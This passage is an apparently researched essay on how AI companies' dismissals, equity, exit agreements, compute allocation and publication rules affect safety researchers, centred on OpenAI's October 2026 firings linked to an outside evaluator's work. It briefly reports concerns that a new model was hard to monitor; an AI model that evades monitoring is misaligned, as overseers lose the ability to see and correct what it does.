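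Two of the three people whom OpenAI dismissed about a month later had worked on that investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identified one of them, Tomek Korbak, as METR's technical point of contact at the company. The other, Mikita Balesni, also worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. She had coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown that would let safety research catch up, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for such a slowdown. All three had posted on X in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers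 Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal first reported the news on 1 October. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, each of them described on X what the company had told them.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when, or put anything in writing.

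NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a similar account from Balesni. He said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied sharing any, called the reason for his dismissal a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to him with specific concerns.

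Wang heard a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't. She also wrote that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October the three also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking the concerns that The Information, a technology news site, had reported on 1 September about how hard the company's new Astra model was to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI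 would use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, to let its safety researchers keep talking openly to outside experts, and to honour its promise to bring outside auditors inside.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company gave to reporters, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

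Much of this can be true at once. Korbak may have heard only about METR even if OpenAI had other reasons. OpenAI's "clear policies" are harder to reconcile with the letter, which describes the company's policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". Perhaps the general rule about sensitive information was clear, but nobody had worked out how it applied to an evaluator whom OpenAI had invited to look at such information. In that case, the three could have broken a clear rule while doing what they believed were their jobs.

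OpenAI has not disclosed which information was involved, who received it or which policies the three broke. Bot Mutiny noted that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies and about how the company protects employees who raise concerns. No outside body is known to have reviewed the evidence. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

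The three researchers' worst fears about METR did not come true. On 16 November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would carry out assessments from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and may set its own priorities within that run. He welcomed the assessments but thought they fell short of the "employee-level access" Sam Altman had promised in September.

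Their other fear, that access would be narrower, has more support. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

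With an approved list, someone in Korbak's position would at least know whether he was allowed to talk. But an employee who wasn't on the list and had an awkward fact to report would have to let the company know that she wanted to talk.

### Telling retaliation from misconduct

Even when a company gives a specific reason for a dismissal, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it was the real one. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false". These accounts don't establish whether the accusation was true or whether her opposition to the plan contributed to her dismissal.

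Dismissals unrelated to safety also lead to contradictory accounts. In January 2026 Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, dismissed its co-founder Barret Zoph. Murati and Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, gave their staff different accounts of his departure, and each had an interest in her own version. Murati reportedly said the reason was "unethical conduct". According to Fortune (2026), Simo said that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he might leave and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday.

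Public statements about a dismissal are weak evidence of whether a company punished a critic or caught someone leaking. In either case, the company will probably describe the dismissal as a matter of trust and withhold the details, and the former employee will probably deny wrongdoing.

A comparison with other employees would be far more informative. Suppose 40 people at a company had shared similar material with outsiders, 10 of them had publicly criticised the company, and the company dismissed three of the 40, all critics. If criticism had played no part, the chance that all three were critics would be about 1.2%. If 30 of the 40 had been critics, the chance would be 41%, and the dismissals would be very weak evidence that criticism mattered. The thousand signatures on the July letter suggest that criticism was not rare in the summer of 2026. The 40 would also need to have similar jobs,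 because someone who deals with outside evaluators every day has more opportunities to break a rule about sharing, and perhaps more reasons to be worried, than someone who never meets one.

Dates would also help. An investigation that began before an employee spoke out is less suspicious than one that began the following week. Other useful evidence would include the rule as it stood when she is supposed to have broken it, any warning she received, and how the company handled other people's earlier breaches. A reason a manager wrote down at the time deserves more weight than one first given after journalists called, especially if the explanation has changed since. It also matters whether the person who made the decision was a target of the criticism.

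This evidence might show that both sides are partly right. An employee may have violated company policy and still have lost her job for speaking out, because her managers would otherwise have overlooked the violation.

OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the October case, though a lawsuit might make some of them public. METR presumably has copies of whatever Korbak sent it. Those could show whether he shared something he shouldn't have, but not whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for sending the same thing.

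## How does pay affect what researchers say and do?

A researcher who loses her job at an AI company loses her salary and, usually, shares worth much more. The size of the loss depends on when she leaves, what the shares are worth by then, and whether the company lets her sell shares she already owns.

### Salary, shares and vesting

AI start-ups were offering researchers base salaries of $350,000 or more in early 2025, up from about $250,000, according to a recruiter interviewed for *Inside the AI talent wars where research scientists get multimillion-dollar stock grants* (Goldman, 2025). A venture capitalist told Goldman that research scientists at later-stage start-ups could also get shares worth $2 million to $4 million.

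The shares vest, meaning the employee gains full ownership of them in instalments, commonly over four years. At many companies, no shares vest until the employee has worked there for a year. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was ending this waiting period so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

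Suppose a researcher joins with a share grant worth $4 million that vests evenly over four years, and the share price triples in the first two. If she resigns or the company dismisses her at that point, she keeps half of the shares and forfeits the other half, each half now worth $6 million. The forfeited half was worth $2 million when she joined, so the rise in the share price has tripled what she would lose by leaving. After three and a half years she would forfeit only $1.5 million at the same share price, which is why companies tend to make new grants before the old ones run out.

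She may find it hard to turn the $6 million she keeps into cash. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and usually need the company's consent to sell them elsewhere. Many therefore wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell a limited number of shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

OpenAI held tender offers worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out at $14 billion.

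When Anthropic held a tender offer in spring 2026, several investors got fewer shares than they wanted because some staff chose not to sell, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). These employees may have been hoping for a better price after a stock-market listing. A listing would also end most of the executives' control over share sales, although employees usually have to wait some months after it before they can sell.

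### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. According to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a non-disclosure clause also barred them from admitting that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who signed also became personally liable, without limit, for any later harm to the company's finances or reputation.

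Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign a non-disparagement agreement. At OpenAI, a departing employee instead stood to lose something she had already earned, a threat that a California employment lawyer called "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. *OpenAI fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports a milder view from a lawyer who drafts such agreements. This lawyer thought that people who receive shares should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected that OpenAI routinely gave them seven days to sign when the original contract had allowed 60.

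One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his shares and wrote that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", according to Vox. He would still have owned the shares, but he might have been unable to sell them for years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, also refused. In a LessWrong discussion started by a user called simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to compensate him, Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He estimated that the shares he had given up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) valued them at nearly $2 million. He still had the duty of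 confidentiality he had accepted when he joined.

Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon's signature was on a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose her vested shares, according to a passage from Vox quoted by the blogger Hasnain.

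Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but Mowshowitz found it implausible that the executives hadn't known about the clause, since such an unusual term is unlikely to get into a company's founding papers by accident. He also pointed out that the chief operating officer had signed exit papers with similar language as late as 29 April, after the company was supposed to have noticed the problem.

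On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It told CNBC (2024) that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

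OpenAI seems never to have carried out its threat, but it hardly needed to. Someone commenting on Mowshowitz's post asked who would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that few people would read. Probably almost nobody would, so the clause could suppress many small complaints that might have mattered together. Former OpenAI staff had promised not to criticise the company and couldn't tell anyone about the promise, so before Vox's report, an outsider who noticed how rarely they criticised it might have concluded that they had little to criticise.

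### What the terms are now

OpenAI doesn't publish its exit agreements, so outsiders must rely on its statements and later conduct. The company says departing employees keep their vested shares and don't have to promise not to criticise it. They still forfeit their unvested shares and have to keep the company's secrets.

Mowshowitz doubted in 2024 that the new promise was legally binding, and noted that it didn't mention tender offers. Former employees could sell in the August 2026 buyback, which is reassuring about tender offers, though it is unclear whether OpenAI excluded any critics. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were publicly attacking the decision within about a week, which suggests they hadn't signed away the right to do so.

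Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such clauses in some of its severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He wrote that the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever threatened anyone's vested shares.

### The bidding for researchers

In 2025 industry insiders told Goldman that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build the most advanced language models. Meta began spending heavily to hire some of them that summer. The names of the people it hired are public, but most of the sums are not.

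Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those staff, and Meta's technology chief told Meta employees that Altman was exaggerating. Meta reportedly offered another researcher, a start-up co-founder, $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the largest offer, which went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, and could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta later in 2025, and neither side has disclosed the terms.

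Thinking Machines lost more people in January 2026. OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Barret Zoph, whose disputed dismissal is discussed above, along with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. A day later, two more researchers were reportedly leaving. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote an anonymous former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with people at Thinking Machines and had heard that some of those leaving were getting "insane packages to return". No one has confirmed an amount.

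A young company can offer shares that might become very valuable, but it can't easily match an established company's cash. Kahn and Goldman found that Google and Meta had also offered researchers shares that vest unusually fast, so that some could sell them within months. Recruiting this way is expensive, and the company loses part of its usual leverage over recruits because they soon have few unvested shares left to forfeit.

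The moves continued through the summer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* noted that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left it for Anthropic. One source told Axios that Dario Amodei worried about people joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. Researchers also mentioned computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, so not every move can be put down to pay.

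Companies' bidding for researchers also draws them away from universities, where they could have checked the companies' claims. Schneier on Security cites an estimate, from a model based on nearly seven million papers, that highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

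### More to lose, and more places to go

High pay gives a researcher a reason to keep quiet and also the means to leave. In the earlier example, a researcher kept quiet if she saw more than a 1% chance that a remark worth $5,000 to her would get her dismissed. If she is halfway through the grant described above and would forfeit $6 million, she would keep quiet if the chance of dismissal were more than one in 1,200. But if a rival lab would replace all but $100,000 of what she lost, she could accept a 5% risk.

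The two effects fall on different people. A famous model designer may have three offers within a week, while a junior safety researcher with the same vesting schedule may have none. A rival may also hesitate to hire someone whose last employer accused her of mishandling secrets. An outside offer makes it easier to leave than to speak out, because the next company probably won't welcome public criticism either.

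Money already in the bank is different because no employer can take it back, and a researcher doesn't need another employer's approval to live on it. Someone who has sold $6 million of shares can afford to be unemployed. Tender offers are therefore a mixed blessing for executives who want to keep staff, because each sale leaves some employees freer to go. Still, wealthy employees don't always feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that they often ask what would happen if their luck changed. People also differ a great deal in how much they will risk, as Kokotajlo showed when he refused to sign with most of his family's wealth at stake. A later section discusses whether scarce researchers can use their outside offers to influence company policy.

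### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause makes an outside offer worth less to a researcher because it forbids her to work for a rival for some time, perhaps a year, after she leaves. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats such clauses as void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. British courts will enforce a clause if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than is reasonable.

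In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some staff in Britain at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, based in London, had six-month non-competes, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. Some received pay while they waited. Google replied that it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and was working at Microsoft, wrote on X that despairing DeepMind staff were asking him how to escape their non-competes.

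Suppose a rival offers the researcher in the example $3 million of shares a year, enough to replace what she would forfeit. A one-year wait costs her $3 million if her old employer pays her nothing, and somewhat less if it pays her salary. She would also return to find that labs had replaced their models several times while she was away. A researcher in London therefore has less leverage when threatening to leave than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The clause doesn't forbid her to criticise the company, but if she spends the wait on paid leave, she is still an employee and owes it loyalty.

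Californian companies can also make leaving risky by suing over what people take with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

The economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much money freedom is worth to scientists. His study is the evidence usually cited for the assumption in Aghion and colleagues' model that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom.

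Comparing the salaries of scientists who are allowed to publish with the salaries of those who aren't can give the wrong answer, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom. Suppose one biologist has an offer of $80,000 from a firm that forbids publication and $60,000 from one that allows it, and a more brilliant biologist has corresponding offers of $120,000 and $90,000. If the first takes the $80,000 job and the second takes the $90,000 job, permission to publish appears to come with higher pay, even though each biologist's offer from the firm that allowed it was 25% lower.

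Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. In the 1999 version of the paper, firms that let employees publish paid 25% less on average. Pay was also lower with permission to publish among non-academic offers alone, but the relationship appeared only when comparing offers to the same person.

The 25% pay discount may understate how much scientists value publishing. If publishing also makes a scientist more useful to her employer, for example by keeping her in touch with colleagues elsewhere, the employer should be willing to pay her more, which would offset part of the discount. But firms that allow publication may also be more pleasant places to work in other ways, and scientists may be accepting lower pay partly for those.

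Later research suggests that how much pay researchers would give up for the right to publish varies widely from person to person. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), asked doctoral students about to enter the job market how much extra pay they would need to take an industrial job without that right. Most preferred to publish, but many would have given up the right for little extra pay. The students were answering a hypothetical question, so the study wasn't a replication. Schneier on Security puts the pay discount at roughly 20%, but it summarizes existing studies and adds no new data.

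Neither percentage can safely be applied to AI. For someone with a $350,000 salary and $1 million of shares vesting each year, a 25% discount is almost $340,000 a year, more than the whole salary of most biologists. Some would still accept it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told Goldman that scientists who can't talk about their work feel they are in a "golden prison" where they will lose their reputation for research. He was also recruiting for a laboratory that published openly, so he had a reason to want them to believe this.

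### Do shares bias judgement about risk?

A researcher with $6 million of unvested shares has a financial interest in concluding that her company's next model is safe to sell. This can affect her work even if she is honest. She might, without noticing, ask for another test when a result is alarming but accept a reassuring result straight away.

People usually reply that shares also give researchers a reason to prevent disasters. A salesperson with a quarterly bonus may not care what happens next year, but an employee whose shares vest over four years will lose a lot of money if a release ruins the company.

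This reply is right about harm to the company, but much of the possible harm would fall on other people. Suppose that launching a model will raise the company's value by 5% unless it causes a disaster, which would make the shares worthless. A shareholder who cares only about her average return should favour the launch if the chance of disaster is below about 4.8%. Now suppose the disaster would also cost outsiders ten times what the company is worth. If we include their losses, the launch is worthwhile only if the chance is below about 0.45%. If the chance is between those two figures, she would gain on average by supporting a launch that does more harm than good on average.

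The argument about long-term success is also weaker if she can sell her shares soon. If a tender offer follows the launch and the disaster comes later, she can take the 5% and avoid the loss on the shares she sold. Vesting prevents this only for shares she doesn't yet own.

No study seems to have tested whether AI researchers who own more shares in their companies judge risks differently. Many of the employees who signed the July letter calling for a slowdown presumably own shares, so a financial stake doesn't prevent people from worrying. But a slowdown that applied to every company might not put any one of them far behind its rivals, whereas a researcher who advises against her own company's launch is arguing for a loss that its rivals won't share.

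The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and bank regulators apply a similar principle to the pay of risk staff. However, the employees who measure the risks of Anthropic's models can own shares in the company. Taking the shares away would remove one source of bias, but unless Anthropic replaced them with cash, its safety researchers would earn far less than the colleagues whose models they test, and some of the best would probably switch to building models.

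## How do status, computing power and publication rules steer research?

Executives can redirect a researcher without dismissing her or cutting her pay. They can give her a new manager, assign her chips to another project, stop sending her information or hold back her papers. They usually have an ordinary business reason, and she may struggle to say exactly what she has lost.

### Titles and reporting lines

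Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, joined Facebook in 2013 to set up a fundamental research laboratory, later known as FAIR. Heikkilä reports in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* that LeCun set three conditions: he would keep his job at New York University, he wouldn't move to California, and the laboratory would publish its results.

The company, now called Meta, changed course after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, created a separate unit to turn research into products faster. The unit's Llama 4 model disappointed in April 2025, and two months later Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according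 to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). Meta also named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, chief scientist of the new division. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives that appointment as one reason LeCun considered stepping down in September. In November the Financial Times reported that he was leaving to found a start-up.

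LeCun insists that Wang never gave him orders. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he told Heikkilä. He also continued to say publicly that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Llama, would never lead to superintelligence. He therefore kept his freedom to speak and his strategic autonomy, meaning he could still choose his own problems, but he had little influence over what Meta built. The people Meta had hired for its new division were committed to language models, and he found it politically difficult to stay.

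A year before the reorganisation, LeCun had argued that reputable scientists must run research laboratories, in a post reproduced in New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024). He thought managers needed research experience to recognise promising ideas and to notice when researchers were deluding themselves, and that scientists wouldn't accept such judgements from anyone else. He also wanted managers to shield unusual projects from senior executives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a leader who understands the work well has more reason to investigate it and overrule people. LeCun thought a good manager puts the scientists in charge and gets out of the way.

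Meta had reasons to choose differently. It was behind its rivals, and LeCun estimated that his preferred alternative, AI that learns how the physical world works from video, might take a decade to mature. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, some of them at FAIR, it said it wanted a more agile unit, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*.

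The results so far don't favour LeCun's rule. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Meta's best model above any that Google had released. The chief executive of Google's laboratory, Demis Hassabis, was a Nobel laureate. But two companies are a small sample, and Meta had put a scientist, Zhao, directly under Wang.

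Hassabis gave up that post in the same month. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, he told staff that he was handing over daily operations to concentrate on the "big picture". He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a scientist who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over with the title of senior vice president, reporting to Pichai.

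Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive, and one said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. LeCun's rule doesn't settle this disagreement, because a scientist still runs the laboratory. Whether its researchers have lost independence depends on how often Pichai overrules Kavukcuoglu, which outsiders can't see.

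### The Superalignment pledge

One of those engineers also said that Google usually responds to an underperforming project with a big reorganisation that reallocates compute and changes priorities. A team that loses its chips may keep its staff but have to give up its most ambitious experiments.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's teams could request "flex" compute for new projects beyond their quarterly budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about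 the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The pledge was also vague. One source said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023 and its annual supply then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over the four years. The team would receive 80 units (5.3% of the total) at 20 units a year, or 20 units (1.3%) at five units a year. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

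Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to him and that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They added that it was fine if safety requirements delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. They emphasized testing the models then under development much more than theories about controlling later ones. OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 people and said the team's work would continue across the company.

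Altman and Brockman may have been right that testing current models was a better use of chips. Executives are entitled to change a research strategy, but researchers had joined or stayed on the team under a public promise, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have told them that the promise had lapsed. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who then returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Kahn doesn't report how often other teams' flex requests failed, so his account can't show that the leaders singled this team out. However, the pledge was supposed to spare the team from competing for compute.

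Several sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. The team's supply had therefore depended on his standing with the executives, and he had voted to dismiss the chief executive.

### Who divides the chips now

AI companies generally don't disclose how much compute each team gets. Anthropic's prospectus separates research from serving customers, but a safety experiment and a training run for the next model both count as research. In a 2025 podcast interview, Brockman described allocating chips at OpenAI as painful. He said senior executives divided them between research and products, and the research leaders then divided research's share among projects. OpenAI's safety teams now belong to the research organisation, so their chips presumably come out of research's share.

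A company could make a promise like OpenAI's checkable by stating how many chip-hours the team will get each year and then publishing how many it used. Publishing only the team's share of the total would reveal little to competitors.

### Access to information

Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee for six months after the attempt to remove Altman. Some press reports said he was still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work.

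Leaders can also block a project by withholding data. A researcher who wants to find out whether users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot needs records of their conversations. If the company withholds them, perhaps to protect users' privacy, she can't begin, even if her manager likes the idea. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, restricted what scientists could learn about one another's work to protect military secrets. An AI company that fears spies has a similar reason to keep its model designs from most of its staff, but its safety researchers may need them to find faults.

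### Permission to publish

The best-known dispute over publication review began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others on the dangers of ever larger language models. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices absorbed from training text, and readers mistaking fluent text for understanding. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

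She asked who had raised the objections and what they were, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also objected to an email she had sent to an internal group criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. She said that she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

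Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the paper appeared at an academic conference the following March.

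Both sides agree that Google wanted the paper withdrawn and that Gebru set conditions for staying, but they disagree about whether this amounted to resigning. Even if Dean's scientific criticism was sound, authors can usually add missing references, so Google's demand for withdrawal is some evidence that it objected to more than the references. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone.

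By 2025 Google's main concern seems to have been competition. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report drew on seven current and former scientists. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now.

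DeepMind defended its policy, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, by saying that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. An embargo is milder than a ban, but models change so quickly that a paper about one model's faults may come out when few people still use that model.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting trade secrets is a weak explanation, because neither kind of research reveals how Google's models are designed. Wanting to look better than OpenAI doesn't fully explain it either, because a company with only that motive would have published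 the research on OpenAI's weaknesses.

According to The Information, Meta also added an extra review of FAIR's papers before publication later that year, and wanted the laboratory to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in heise's *FAIR*, replied, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both the report and the denial could be true, since an extra review can delay a paper or discourage its author without preventing publication. But Meta had weakened one of the conditions on which LeCun had joined. When an employer tightens its publication rules, researchers who accepted lower pay in order to publish, like Stern's biologists, lose part of what they bargained for.

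WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. People close to the team said that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about economic harm from AI. OpenAI denied this and said that it had widened the team's scope. In an internal message, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a company that puts AI into the world should work on solutions as well as publish research about problems. That aim is reasonable, but economists may have trouble publishing findings about problems they can't offer a solution to.

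The rules in 2026 are hard to establish because the companies don't usually publish them. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced that it has relaxed its 2025 restrictions.

### What companies publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined the published record directly. They collected papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They give the total as 9,439, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability: 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. (Their table of all generative AI papers adds up to only 8,261. The difference is exactly 1,178, so either the table leaves out the safety papers or the total counts them twice.)

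Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. By that count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000. Within safety research, the companies concentrated on shaping and testing models before release. Only 4% of all their papers dealt with a set of high-risk uses and harms, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

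The gap varies widely by subject. The table lists the number of papers on some subjects and their share of each group's total.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
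| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

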